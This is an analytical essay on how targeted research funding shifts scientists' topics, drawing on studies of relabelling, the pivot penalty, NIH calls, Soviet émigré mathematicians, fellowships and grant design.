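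Nanotechnology is the usual example of relabelling. When governments began funding it, researchers in many fields had reason to describe their work as nanotechnology. Gläser and Laudel call such a name an umbrella term, meaning one of unclear scope that helps scientists win support for work they can't yet describe precisely. Such a term can also make separate efforts look like one. Bensaude-Vincent, whose work they cite, found that researchers in nanotechnology, materials science and synthetic biology remained firmly grounded in their original disciplines.

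This is consistent with relabelling but does not establish it. A chemist who starts making nanoparticles is still a chemist, but may have had to learn a great deal to make them. Gläser and Laudel do not estimate how much nanotechnology research was old work with a new name. Estimating this would require comparing each paper that adopted the term with the same laboratory's earlier work.

Labels can also have consequences later. Arie Rip, a scholar of science policy, observed that the promises scientists make to win funding become expectations that their field has to meet. For example, if a laboratory calls itself a nanotechnology laboratory to get its first grant, reviewers of its second application may expect to see nanotechnology research.

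Scientists probably relabel existing work more often when they have no other way to fund it. In 1996, Leydesdorff and Gauthier compared how Dutch and Canadian researchers responded to national programmes for priority technologies. The Dutch used the money to expand research in the chosen areas, while the Canadians seem to have treated it as an alternative source of funds for what they were already doing. Leydesdorff and Gauthier thought this was partly because Dutch researchers had more basic funding that didn't depend on winning grants, so they could keep their old projects and use the new money for new ones.

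If this is right, a funder who pays for a targeted programme by cutting general funding encourages researchers to relabel their work. But the same cut may eventually change what gets studied. Gläser and Laudel report that by 2014 Dutch science had lost its slack, and that fields outside the priorities could disappear as a result. Some researchers in those fields might continue by relabelling their work, and the rest would have to leave.

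### Grants that pay for a different topic

A grant's label can also hide a change of topic. Reviewers tend to prefer proposals that build on an applicant's earlier work, so new lines of work are hard to fund. Gläser and Laudel cite several studies, including one by Laudel from 2006, in which scientists got around this by "bootlegging", or using an existing grant to start new research that it wasn't awarded for. A scientist might win $500,000 to continue studying muscle, spend $50,000 of it on early experiments on nerves, and use the results to apply for a grant on nerves.

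A study that relied on grant labels would date this scientist's change of topic to the second grant, although it began during the first. It might also conclude that a call for nerve research had attracted the scientist to the topic, when the scientist had already switched.

Research can drift from its grant without any such plan. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers for *Why researchers change direction* and found that their work often changed, in many different ways, between the grant award and the resulting publications. Almost all mentioned lucky accidents, and several said that these often came out of failures. Researchers also changed direction because of a new collaborator or because their institution told them to, as when malaria researchers had to work on COVID.

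Funders also affected how far researchers could move from their original topics. Many of those who changed direction could do so because their grants gave them some protected space. One researcher compared some funders to trains, which can only reach the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore the landscape. By this account, a strict funder is more likely to get research on the topic it named, but may stop researchers from following up a more useful discovery.

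Coburn's interviews can't show how often drift happens across biomedicine. She interviewed only 21 people, and researchers may prefer to describe a change as curiosity or good luck rather than as a failure to do what they promised. But she cites studies from 2024 which found that research in one area leads to advances in another more than half the time. A mismatch between a grant and its papers is therefore weak evidence that the scientist misled the funder.

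The scientist's earlier papers also help show whether the work is new. If someone wins a grant on bacteria and keeps publishing the same influenza research, it is reasonable to suspect relabelling. If they publish on fungi, which they had never studied, the grant did change their direction, but not toward the topic the funder intended.

### How to tell a new topic from a new label

Most studies of research direction compare the words scientists use, which scientists can change without changing their research. For example, a virologist can make an influenza paper look closer to a funding call on drug-resistant bacteria by adding a sentence about such bacteria to the abstract.

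Changing what a paper cites takes more effort than relabelling it. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, uses citations to sort publications into topics. It covers more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programmes and 80,000 from 70 untargeted programmes, all run by funders in Switzerland, Norway and Denmark. For each grant, it compares the topics the lead scientist published on before and after. The untargeted grants show how much topics change when no funder is steering them.

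They presented their first results in 2025 and described a close match between targeted funding and what scientists publish. The programmes could have changed people's topics, or picked people who already worked on the targeted ones. Comparing papers from before and after the grants can distinguish between these explanations.

In biomedicine, another option is to use the subject headings that the National Library of Medicine gives to papers. There are more than 30,000 headings, and a paper typically has about 12, of which four mark its main topics (Alnor 2026, *Specialisation and experience of research teams*). If Alzheimer's appears only among a paper's minor headings, the paper may do little more than mention the disease. Headings are harder to manipulate than an author's own keywords, but an abstract written to please a funder could still mislead software that assigns headings from abstracts.

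Trends in neighbouring subjects are another clue to whether the work is new. Suppose coronavirus research grows by 50 papers a year after a funding call. If influenza research shrinks by the same amount, scientists may have switched viruses or only relabelled their work. If influenza research also grows, relabelling is less likely.

Scientists can't easily change only the label when a topic requires particular materials, such as human embryonic stem cells. In 2001 the Bush administration allowed federal money for research on existing lines of these cells but not on new ones. Furman and colleagues found that American research with the cells declined until 2003, then recovered thanks to elite universities with other sources of money and to collaborations abroad. Relabeling alone would not easily explain either the decline or the recovery.

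*Science under Threat* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) is the most direct attempt to test whether researchers change their topics or only their wording, though it examines a threat to funding rather than targeted grants. In early 2025, the press reported that US agencies were screening grants for a list of words that included "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis". The paper studies whether economists responded by avoiding the words or the subjects. It uses about 28,000 working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026 to compare economists at universities that rely heavily on federal research money with economists at universities that rely on it less.

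Rohner and colleagues had a language model judge whether each flagged word appeared in the context of gender, race or the environment, because a word like "equity" can mean fairness between groups or shares in a company. At the more exposed universities, the share of papers using a flagged word in one of these contexts fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to other universities. There was no such fall when they counted the words in any context.

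They then checked whether the papers that disappeared were about these subjects or only mentioned them. About half of the decline came from papers whose main research question concerned gender, race or the environment. But this test still counts only papers that use a flagged word, so an economist who kept the same question and avoided the listed words would also seem to have dropped the subject. We therefore can't conclude that half of the response was a real change of topic and the other half a change of wording.

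Avoiding flagged words would be difficult in a paper about the gender pay gap, but easier in one about the climate. Before 2025, 85 percent of papers on gender or race used a flagged word in that context, compared with 25 percent of papers on the environment. Rohner and colleagues also had the model classify the topic of each abstract without using the list of flagged words. This guards better against relabelling, because a paper on carbon taxes counts as a paper on the environment whatever its authors call it.

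The size of the response is also uncertain. Grouping individual economists by their own university, instead of by where most of their co-authors worked, gave a fall of only 1.2 points, which could have been due to chance. The economists also faced political pressure, and the decline extended to papers that didn't acknowledge any federal funding. Taking up a topic for money usually requires learning something new, which giving one up out of fear does not. A call could therefore produce much more relabelling than the list did, or much less movement.

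A funder could apply the same idea to its own grants. Before announcing the winners, it could save each applicant's recent papers. Several years later, it could remove its name and the call's key terms from the old and new papers, then ask specialists what question each paper addresses and what methods it uses. Including rejected applicants would show how many of the changes would have happened without the grant. If there were more good applicants than the funder could support, it could choose among them by lottery so that reviewers' preferences wouldn't distort the comparison.

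## Is work done after a change of topic any good?

The further scientists move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tends to have. Yet scientists who won the NIH's targeted grants seem to have used the money at least as productively as those who won open ones. These findings can both be true because most scientists who answered the NIH's calls had not moved far.

### The pivot penalty

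Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how far researchers move by looking at the journals they cite. For each author of a paper, they counted how often each journal appeared in the references of that author's work from the previous three years. They then compared those counts with the new paper's references:

pivot = 1 − (old · new) / (‖old‖ × ‖new‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum, over all journals, of the old count times the new count. ‖old‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared old counts, and ‖new‖ is the same for the new counts. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions as before scores 0, and a paper that cites none of them scores 1.

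Suppose a virologist's recent papers cite a virology journal 30 times and an immunology journal 40 times. The virologist's next paper cites the immunology journal 6 times and a bacteriology journal 8 times. The products of the two counts for each journal add up to 240, and the square roots of the summed squares are 50 and 10, so the pivot is 1 − 240/500, or 0.52. That is below the 2020 median of 0.60 for papers not on COVID-19. The median may be this high partly because a single paper has room to cite only some of the journals its author usually draws on.

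Hill and colleagues studied 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Patents rarely cite journals, so for inventors the team instead used the technology classes of the earlier patents that each patent cites. They called a paper or patent a hit if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year.

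*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), a draft with almost the same data, reported that 7.4 percent of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. For patents, the figures were 8.0 and 3.8 percent.

Weaker scientists may change topic more often, so Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person. A researcher's smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the rest of their work, and their largest pivots were 1.8 points less likely. This comparison reduces the gap between the smallest and largest pivots from 5.2 points to 3.9, so about a quarter of the gap comes from differences in who changes topic, and the rest remains when comparing one person's papers.

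The penalty appeared in 93 percent of the 154 fields studied, and since 1970 it has grown in 88 percent of them. Large pivots were even rarer among the top 1 percent and top 0.1 percent of papers than among ordinary hits, so a distant move is not a high-risk, high-reward bet either.

### Why distant work does worse

A newcomer may do worse because they know less about the topic, or because nobody in the new field knows them. Hill and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing papers by the same researcher in the same journal at around the same time, since a journal's readers should treat its authors' reputations fairly consistently. The penalty was 28 percent less steep in this comparison, so reputation probably matters, but most of the penalty remained. It was also strong among early-career researchers, who have little reputation to lose.

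Citations in papers written after a large pivot suggest that the researchers lacked expertise in their new topic. These papers were more likely to combine sources that are rarely cited together, as one would hope from an outsider, but they drew less on the combinations that specialists routinely use. Earlier research had found that the most successful papers are mostly conventional, with a small unusual element.

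Other commentators put more weight on rewards. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) blamed the incentive structure of science. According to Academica, *Nature*'s editors wanted science to encourage and celebrate the exploration of new fields. Better incentives might persuade more scientists to change topics, but they would improve the quality of the work less if the main problem is that newcomers have a lot to learn.

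Hill and colleagues also used 13,456 retractions to study moves forced by something outside a scientist's control. Scientists who had cited a paper that was later found unreliable had a reason to leave that line of work, while scientists who had cited other papers from the same journal and year did not. Compared with the second group, the first group's average pivot rose by 0.025 and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among those who had cited the retracted paper more than once, the average pivot rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

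These numbers are too large for the pivots alone to explain. If the pivots did explain them, increasing pivot size from 0 to 1 would lower the hit rate by about 16 percentage points, which is more than twice the hit rate of even the smallest pivots. Retractions probably hurt these scientists in other ways, for example by casting doubt on results they were still using. Losing a line of work hurts scientists, but we can't tell from retractions how much of the harm comes from how far they move from their old topic.

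### The turn to COVID-19

The pandemic drew scientists to a new topic on a scale no funder could match. Nobody had studied COVID-19 before 2020, but by May of that year 4.5 percent of all new papers were about it. Every field contributed, including economics, education and law. The median pivot for a COVID paper was 0.82, and scientists moved further from their earlier work in their COVID papers than in their other papers that year.

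It was too early to count citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each paper by how often earlier papers in its journal had been hits. COVID papers appeared in better journals than other papers did, but the advantage shrank the further authors moved from their past work. The 45 percent of COVID papers with the largest pivots appeared in worse journals, on average, than papers on other subjects with a median pivot or less. Editors were eager for papers on the pandemic, but scientists who had moved far from their past work still lost most of the benefit of working on it.

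Working with others helped, though it did not remove the penalty. COVID papers had 1.5 more authors than usual for their fields, and more of those authors were working together for the first time. Larger teams and teams with new collaborators tended to have more impact, but within each kind of team, papers with larger pivots still had less impact.

The penalty also appeared whether or not a paper acknowledged a grant, both in COVID research and in science as a whole. Funding might still help. Grants mostly supported papers with small pivots, presumably because scientists had won them for work close to what they already did. A grant that paid a virologist to spend a year learning bacteriology might do more to improve the virologist's first papers on bacteria.

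### Objections to the penalty

Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, summarise a review of the draft for The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research. The reviewer praised the data and the breadth of the findings but had four concerns: the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance, changes in what journals want, the timing of rewards, and benefits of pivoting that the study had barely explored.

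Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis using the fields of the cited papers instead of their journals. This made the pivots look smaller, but the penalty remained.

Changes in journals' preferences are harder to rule out. Editors may have become less welcoming to outsiders, which could have increased the penalty even if expertise matters no more than it used to. But inventors don't need an editor's approval, and their penalty has also grown, in 76 percent of technology classes. Judging by how share prices moved when companies received patents, investors also seem to have valued the patents with the largest pivots 29 percent less than those with the smallest.

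The concern about timing matters most to a funder. Distant work might take longer to gain recognition, although Hill and colleagues found much the same penalty when they counted citations over longer or shorter periods. A newcomer's work might also improve with practice. Hill and colleagues' measure is poorly suited to detecting that, because once a virologist has published only on bacteria for three years, another paper on bacteria counts as a small pivot. The penalty therefore describes what happens when people arrive at a topic, and is little guide to how good they eventually become. Hill and colleagues leave open whether someone whose first attempt fails should give up or keep learning.

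They also count every paper that lists a researcher as an author, so some "pivots" may be favours to colleagues. A statistician who spends a week helping a cancer team has not tried to become a cancer researcher. A newcomer can also be useful in ways that citations to their own papers don't measure, for instance by teaching a method to specialists who then use it in more successful work.

### What the NIH's grants produced

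Myers asked how much winning a grant increases the number of papers scientists publish, and whether targeted grants do better or worse than open ones. Reviewers score the proposals, and the highest-scoring ones are funded until the money runs out. Myers compared scientists just above that cutoff with those just below it. Their proposals are about equally good, so if the scientists above the cutoff go on to publish more, the grant is the likely reason. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would overstate the effect of grants, because reviewers try to pick the best proposals.

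His sample contained 29,488 open applications and 4,949 applications to calls. The averages below include winners and losers, and count only papers on which the applicant was first or last author. In biomedicine, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, and the last author is usually the head of the laboratory.

| | Open competition | Targeted calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers before applying | 17.5 | 17.3 |
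| Average impact factor of journals before applying | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| New investigators | 26% | 20% |
| Proposals for studies involving people | 38% | 60% |
| Money requested | $1.86m | $1.87m |
| Papers after the decision | 9.0 | 10.3 |

According to ACSH, Myers estimated in a 2018 draft that winning a targeted grant increased publications by 16 to 24 percent. Applied to the averages in the table, that is about 1.5 to 2.2 extra papers per grant, at roughly $840,000 to $1.2 million each. Open applicants asked for almost the same money but published less, so an open grant would have had to raise their output by about 19 to 28 percent to match that cost per extra paper. Myers's more favourable verdict on calls in the 2020 article suggests that an extra paper cost more in the open competition. These costs are rough because they combine percentages from the draft with averages from the published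 appendix.

The extra papers do not seem to have been worse. In the version of Myers's analysis with the most controls, winning either kind of grant raised the average impact factor of the scientist's journals (a measure of how often other researchers cite them) by about 7 percent. In other versions, the figure for calls ranged from 5 to 18 percent, but none showed a reliable difference between calls and the open competition.

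Myers attributes the advantage of calls to more productive scientists, but these scientists had previously published no more than open applicants, and in slightly less prominent journals. Perhaps they were better at turning a grant into papers. Fewer of them were new investigators, so more already had a working laboratory, and a study that follows a group of patients can produce many papers from the same data. Either would help explain why calls did well without implying that changing topic makes a scientist more productive.

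### How both findings can be true

Hill and colleagues compared work close to a scientist's earlier topics with work further away, while Myers compared winning and losing applicants for the same funding. Suppose a scientist could write ten good papers on their old topic, five on a new topic without a grant, or six on the new topic with one. Myers's method would show a 20 percent gain from the grant, but a comparison with the old topic would show a 40 percent loss from the move.

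The loss was probably much smaller for scientists who answered NIH calls, because most of them had changed topic only slightly. A team that switches from one monkey vaccine to another will still cite many of the same journals, so Hill and colleagues would hardly count it as a pivot.

A programme's average results can therefore overstate what a funder would gain by expanding it. In an invented example, a call funds 80 nearby scientists, whose papers are hits 7 percent of the time, and 20 distant ones, whose hit rate is 2 percent. The average is 6 percent. If the funder has run out of nearby scientists and recruits 50 more distant ones, the average falls only to 4.7 percent, even though just 2 percent of the new recruits' papers are hits. The funder will probably have paid more for each of those recruits too.

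Changing topic might still be worthwhile. Citations measure what other researchers find useful, which may not be what society needs, and a neglected topic has few researchers to cite the work. But the penalty reflects more than academic taste. In the draft, inventors were also 43 percent less likely to cite papers with the largest pivots than papers with the smallest.

Comparing papers by the same person gives a rough idea of how much more valuable the new topic has to be to justify a move. If the person's usual hit rate is 5 percent, their nearest work has a rate of 7.1 percent and their most distant work 3.2 percent. Moving them the full distance would make sense only if a hit on the new topic were worth at least 2.2 times as much as a hit on the old one, before counting the cost of persuading them. A treatment for a new pandemic could easily be worth that much more, but work on a topic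 that is only slightly neglected might not be.

### Recruits from near and from far

A funder who recruits a scientist from a neighbouring topic can expect work of about the scientist's usual quality from the start. The main risk is paying for papers the scientist would have written anyway.

A researcher from a distant field is more likely to add work that the topic would not otherwise have had, but their first papers will probably disappoint. The funder can make good work more likely by pairing them with a specialist who knows what others have already tried. It should also give them time to learn before it judges the results, though no one yet knows whether their later papers catch up.

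If the work is urgent, it may be better to hire people who already know the subject, as Hill and colleagues suggest companies do. This is possible only if such people exist, and Hill and colleagues argue that funders should support a wide variety of scientists before anyone knows which ones will be needed. They also argue that the pandemic would probably have been worse without the few scientists who were already prepared for it.

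## Are students and newcomers easier to steer than established scientists?

Newcomers are probably easier to steer because they have less to give up. When Soviet mathematicians arrived in the United States in the 1990s, new American mathematicians turned away from the arrivals' subjects much more than established American mathematicians did. But newcomers need years of training, and someone has to provide it, so research by people who are easy to attract isn't necessarily cheap.

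Myers's estimated elasticity of about 0.1 for the NIH is an average across new and experienced scientists, who respond differently. In his doctoral thesis, he estimated the price of redirection using scientists with NIH experience, but found that those who had never held an NIH grant responded most to the agency's calls. Someone without a grant has no funded project to abandon, and may also apply for almost any money on offer, whether or not they want to change topic.

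However, new investigators made up a smaller share of the applicants to calls than of those to the open competition. Most new investigators have also already spent years on a topic by the time they apply for a first NIH grant, so we need other evidence to see how people respond before they have chosen one.

### American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West and concentrated on different subjects. After 1992, more than 1,000 of them (about a tenth of the total) emigrated, and around a third of those settled in the United States. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) used 711,497 papers by American mathematicians to see how their topics changed.

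They sorted mathematics into 73 fields and called the ten largest in the Soviet Union "Soviet-style". The two largest, partial and ordinary differential equations, made up 18 percent of Soviet papers but 5 percent of American ones. The arrivals could have made the Soviet-style fields more attractive by bringing new ideas, or less attractive by competing for jobs and attention.

Competition seems to have mattered more. In the 1980s, Americans whose first paper was in a Soviet-style field had a 30 to 35 percent chance of writing each later paper outside those fields. By 2005 the chance was about 50 percent. Mathematicians who started in other fields became no more likely to move into Soviet-style ones. After controlling for experience and individual differences, the chance of moving rose by 12 percentage points more for those who started in Soviet-style fields than for those who started elsewhere.

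Immigration can't explain the whole 12-point rise, because mathematicians in the rest of the world were also leaving these fields, with a rise of about 9 points. Measured by their past output, the émigrés added 3.4 percent to the supply of mathematicians in the United States and 2.0 percent elsewhere. If movement rises in proportion to supply, the 1.4-point difference in supply accounts for the 3-point difference in movement, and the full American influx accounts for about 7.5 of the 12 points.

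New American mathematicians also became less likely to start in Soviet-style fields. Of those who began publishing before 1992, 32 percent wrote their first paper in one of these fields, compared with 25 percent of those who began later. Relative to newcomers in the rest of the world, the American share fell by 5.5 points.

We can roughly compare this with the response of established mathematicians, about a third of whom had started in Soviet-style fields. If the extra 3 points in America came entirely from this third leaving those fields, the share of established mathematicians' papers in those fields fell by about 1 point more than it did abroad. If the extra points came entirely from the other two-thirds staying away, it fell by about 2 points more. Either way, the newcomers' response of 5.5 points was much bigger, perhaps three to five times as big.

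Borjas and Doran point out that newcomers choosing a first topic don't face the difficulty of switching from an old one, which probably explains part of the difference. But the newcomers also had more reason to avoid the competition, because they were looking for jobs while many established mathematicians already had tenure. In 1991–92, citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13 percent of new faculty posts in American mathematics, when unemployment among new PhDs was very high. A funder whose offer is worth the same to both groups might therefore see a smaller difference in how they respond.

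### Why the best mathematicians stayed

Established mathematicians also differed among themselves. Borjas and Doran estimated how much the influx raised a mathematician's chance of publishing outside the Soviet-style fields for the first time, relative to the equivalent move by people from other fields. In percentage points, the estimate is

rise = 21.6 − 3.5 × tenured − 6.2 × papers per year

where "tenured" is 1 for anyone who had been publishing for at least ten years by 1992 and 0 for everyone else. For someone who wrote one paper a year, the rise was 15 points without tenure and 12 with it. For someone without tenure who wrote 3.5 papers a year, which put them in the top 1 percent, there was no rise at all. The effect of tenure is less certain than the effect of output, because it disappears when the measure is how often people published outside their first field.

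Borjas and Doran think the best mathematicians could have left the Soviet-style fields fairly easily, but stayed because they gained the most from having Soviet colleagues nearby. They infer this from the gap between a mathematician's previous paper and their first one outside those fields. That gap rose from 2.3 years before 1992 to 5.1 years afterwards, but it grew less for prolific mathematicians. Some of those who switched may have done so because they were already struggling to publish, so the move didn't necessarily cause the delay.

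If they are right, a leading scientist who ignores a funding call may already have something better to work on. Paying for retraining would not persuade this scientist to switch topics, but offering a more interesting problem might.

### Age, rank and security

Professors often take up new topics but seldom leave their old ones. In *Off the Beaten Path*, Kelchtermans, Neicu and Veugelers (2022) followed 734 professors in science, engineering and biomedicine at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, from 1992 to 2001. They divided research into 194 fields and counted a professor as entering a new one only if the professor published in it again later. Two-thirds entered at least one new field by this measure, but only 9 percent changed their main field.

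Kelchtermans and colleagues found that professors became less likely to enter new fields as their careers went on. But among people with equally long careers, those in higher ranks were more likely to enter new fields, and full professors were the most likely. The researchers attribute this difference between ranks to the promotion system, which rewards a steady flow of papers and so discourages junior staff from taking risks. The difference is fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for changes within each discipline over time.

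Young researchers may therefore give up the least by changing topic, but a failed attempt may also harm them the most. A doctoral student can choose a topic freely at the start, whereas an assistant professor five years from a tenure decision has already chosen one and may not be able to go two years without papers.

Tenure seems to have opposite effects in different studies. Kelchtermans and colleagues cite Franzoni and Rossi-Lamastra, who found that tenured scientists were more likely to diversify, whereas tenure made the American mathematicians less likely to leave a crowded field. These findings are compatible, because a secure job makes it safer both to explore and to stay in a field when competitors arrive. Another study by Borjas and Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, with similarly brilliant contenders. The winners published less after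 the award because they began to study unfamiliar topics.

Money alone did little to move the Leuven professors into new fields. The university's own grants paid between €475,000 and €1.6 million over four or five years for topics the applicants chose themselves, so winners had the time and freedom to explore. About a quarter of funded professors entered a new field in a given year, compared with a fifth of the others. The difference disappeared once Kelchtermans and colleagues accounted for the kind of professors who win grants, who would have entered more new fields anyway.

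They did find that grants raised the chance that a professor entering a new field would choose a very distant one. But this is weak evidence for policy, because the estimated rise was 50 percentage points when only 13 percent of all entries were that distant, and it lost statistical significance when they controlled for the year. The study also does not show how these professors would have responded to a targeted call, since nobody was asking them to work on a particular topic.

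### Outsiders who wait for a funeral

A leading scientist's presence can also keep people out of a topic. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They identified the narrow subfields around each scientist's recent papers, using the same related-articles algorithm as Myers, and compared them with the subfields of similar scientists who had not died.

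After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while other researchers published 8.6 percent more. Within five years, the increase had made up for the decline. The number of NIH grants supporting the other researchers' papers also rose by about 12 percent.

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the dead scientist's competitors. These newcomers had usually worked in science already. Azoulay and colleagues identified them from a roster of medical school faculty, so we can learn little from their results about the students in these laboratories. But the results do show that established scientists will move into a topic when it becomes more welcoming. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little support for the physicist Max Planck's idea that older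 scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

The outsiders' work was often very good. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the top 1 percent by citations rose by 38 percent, while the number in the bottom quarter fell slightly, if at all. The subfields are so narrow that many of the outsiders may have come from closely related topics, which could explain why they seem to have avoided the pivot penalty. They also came without anyone recruiting them, presumably because they had a promising idea. They worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on literature from outside it.

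The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH review panel and only three edited a journal. The increase was 13 percent in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and 4 percent in the others, so Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. They found weaker signs that surviving collaborators could still discourage entry, especially where they sat on funding panels or formed a close-knit group. These comparisons between subfields are only correlations.

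A larger grant may not overcome this reluctance, because an outsider who expects the leading laboratory to reach a result first, or to dismiss the outsider's result, will expect less credit for working on the topic. A funder could help by choosing reviewers from outside the leader's circle. A very new topic may have no such leader, but it will also have few people who can train students.

### How students get their topics

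A fellowship goes to the student, who can often take it to a supervisor of their choice. Research grants reach students through the supervisors who hire them. The Leuven professors used their grants mostly to hire PhD students and postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a PhD). A student hired on a grant for influenza research will probably study influenza, so funders can also steer students through the grants they give supervisors.

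Students may also lead their supervisors into new fields. At Leuven, professors with more students finishing PhDs were more likely to enter new fields, and the fields they entered were further from their own. Kelchtermans and colleagues suggest that students try out ideas that a professor has no time to explore. But professors who already wanted to explore may have taken on students to help them do it. If students do have this effect, a fellowship for one student could also draw a professor into a new field, and more cheaply than a grant would.

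A fellowship draws a student into a field only if the student would otherwise have done something else. As with the newcomers to Alzheimer's research, counting the people funded won't show whether this happened, and even a comparison of narrow winners with narrow losers could miss an effect. If the winner would have joined the same laboratory anyway on the supervisor's grant, the fellowship frees that money, and the supervisor may spend it on a second student.

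### Are fellowships the cheapest way to steer research?

A fellowship costs much less than a large research grant, but the cost per additional researcher depends on how many fellows entered the field because of the funding and how many stay. In an invented example, a funder pays for 100 PhD students at $50,000 a year each for five years, a total of $25 million.

| Fellows who would otherwise have chosen another topic | Share who stay on the topic afterwards | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
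|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 100% | 100 | $250,000 |
| 60 | 50% | 30 | $833,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | $2.5 million |

Myers's draft estimated that moving an experienced scientist one standard deviation costs an extra $1 million a year, or $4 million over a four-year grant. Even the last row of the table looks cheap by comparison, but a grant also pays for staff and equipment, and an experienced scientist can start work at once. The fellows still need research money and a job when they finish, and most will produce little in the meantime.

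Training also takes longer than it used to. Kelchtermans and colleagues cite the argument that scientists specialise more because they have ever more to learn before they can contribute. A postdoctoral fellowship avoids some of the delay because the recipient already knows how to do research, but the recipient has also spent several years on another topic and so has a switching cost too.

The shortage of supervisors may matter more than the stipends. If ten people know a topic well enough to supervise, and each can take one new student a year, ten students a year can get good training. A funder that offers thirty fellowships a year will have to place twenty students with supervisors who are still learning the topic themselves, and whose first papers on it will probably disappoint. The funder may have to persuade some established scientists to move from neighbouring topics before it can make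 good use of more students.

Borjas and Doran argue that graduate students consider a field's long-term prospects as well as how well it suits their skills. The share of new American mathematicians starting in Soviet-style fields kept falling until 2007, long after most of the émigrés had arrived. Mathematicians rarely need grants to prove theorems, so research money is unlikely to explain the decline. If career prospects explain it, a funder who pays for permanent posts in a topic could attract students to it without paying them anything. A funder who pays only for fellowships may see many of the fellows leave when their stipends end.

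A fellow in alignment research who leaves academia for a frontier lab may go on doing the same work there. But if the fellow leaves research altogether, the field may have lost five years of a supervisor's time, and supervisors are scarce.

The best argument for fellowships is that recipients who stay in a field may stay for decades. Students find it harder to switch topics as they build on their first one, and this same difficulty makes established scientists expensive to move. In the 1980s, American mathematicians who had started in the Soviet-style fields wrote 65 to 70 percent of their later papers in those fields, compared with about 20 percent for those who had started elsewhere. Some of this difference reflects taste and talent, which a fellowship can't change. If even part of it comes from the choice of first topic, a funder who can wait ten years for results may get far more research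 from a student than from a professor who returns to their old work after one grant.

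## Does the form of the funding matter?

The form of a grant probably matters more for who applies than for what the winner studies. In a survey of American professors, realistic changes in a grant's size or length made little difference to how they planned to use it. The best evidence of a larger effect comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that supports leading biomedical scientists for years at a time. But HHMI gives them more money, time and freedom at once, so it is hard to tell which affects their research.

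### Funding people instead of projects

A standard NIH grant pays for a project the scientist has described in advance. It lasts up to five years, and then the scientist has to compete to renew it. HHMI appoints a person instead and tolerates early failure. It recently lengthened its appointments from five years to seven, arguing that stable support lets scientists take more risk.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared how the work of HHMI investigators and similarly successful NIH-funded scientists changed after the HHMI appointments. HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison would predict, and 96 percent more in the most-cited 1 percent. They also published more papers with very few citations and were more likely to change the direction of their research.

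We would expect scientists who took more risks to have both more hits and more flops. If HHMI had only picked better scientists, their flops should have become rarer. The flops are weaker evidence than the hits, though, because someone who writes 39 percent more papers with the same mix of quality will write 39 percent more bad ones.

HHMI may also have chosen scientists who were about to do something bold. Matching people on past success can't rule this out, because two scientists with equally good records may have very different plans. The results also apply to an elite group, most of whom probably had tenure or were clearly on their way to it, so they could survive a failure that might have ended someone else's career.

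### Larger grants and longer grants

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, used imaginary grants to separate the effect of a grant's size from the effect of its length. Their questions were part of the survey in which Myers had asked American professors how much time they spend seeking money. Each of 4,175 professors imagined suddenly receiving a grant that they could spend on any research project. Myers and Tham randomly varied the grant's size, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. The professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make.

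The table shows the share who picked each change, and how many percentage points it would rise or fall if the grant were twice as large or twice as long.

| Change | Share picking it | Twice the money | Twice the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Work faster | 36% | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
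| Improve accuracy | 17% | −0.2 | +1.2 |

Larger grants led professors to favour expanding their existing work, while smaller ones led them towards new directions. Myers and Tham suggest one reason may be that a new line of work may need something scarce, such as a postdoc with the right skills, so a professor can usefully spend only a little money exploring it. The professors also planned to spend a smaller share of larger grants on students and staff. This could be another reason if students do much of the exploring, as Kelchtermans and colleagues suggested the Leuven professors' students did.

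The effect on new directions may not be real. Myers and Tham tested ten effects at once, and after they corrected for this, there was a 12 percent chance of seeing a result this strong by luck alone. Only the two effects on speed and the effect of money on ongoing projects remained clearly significant after the correction. The professors also had to pick exactly two changes, so someone with $2 million might start more new projects than someone with $100,000 and still leave new projects out of the two they picked.

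Even taken at face value, the effect is small. A twentyfold increase, from the smallest grant to the largest, lowers the share of professors who pick new directions by about 5 percentage points. Funders rarely change a grant by more than 15 to 30 percent, which would shift the share giving any answer by only a point or two.

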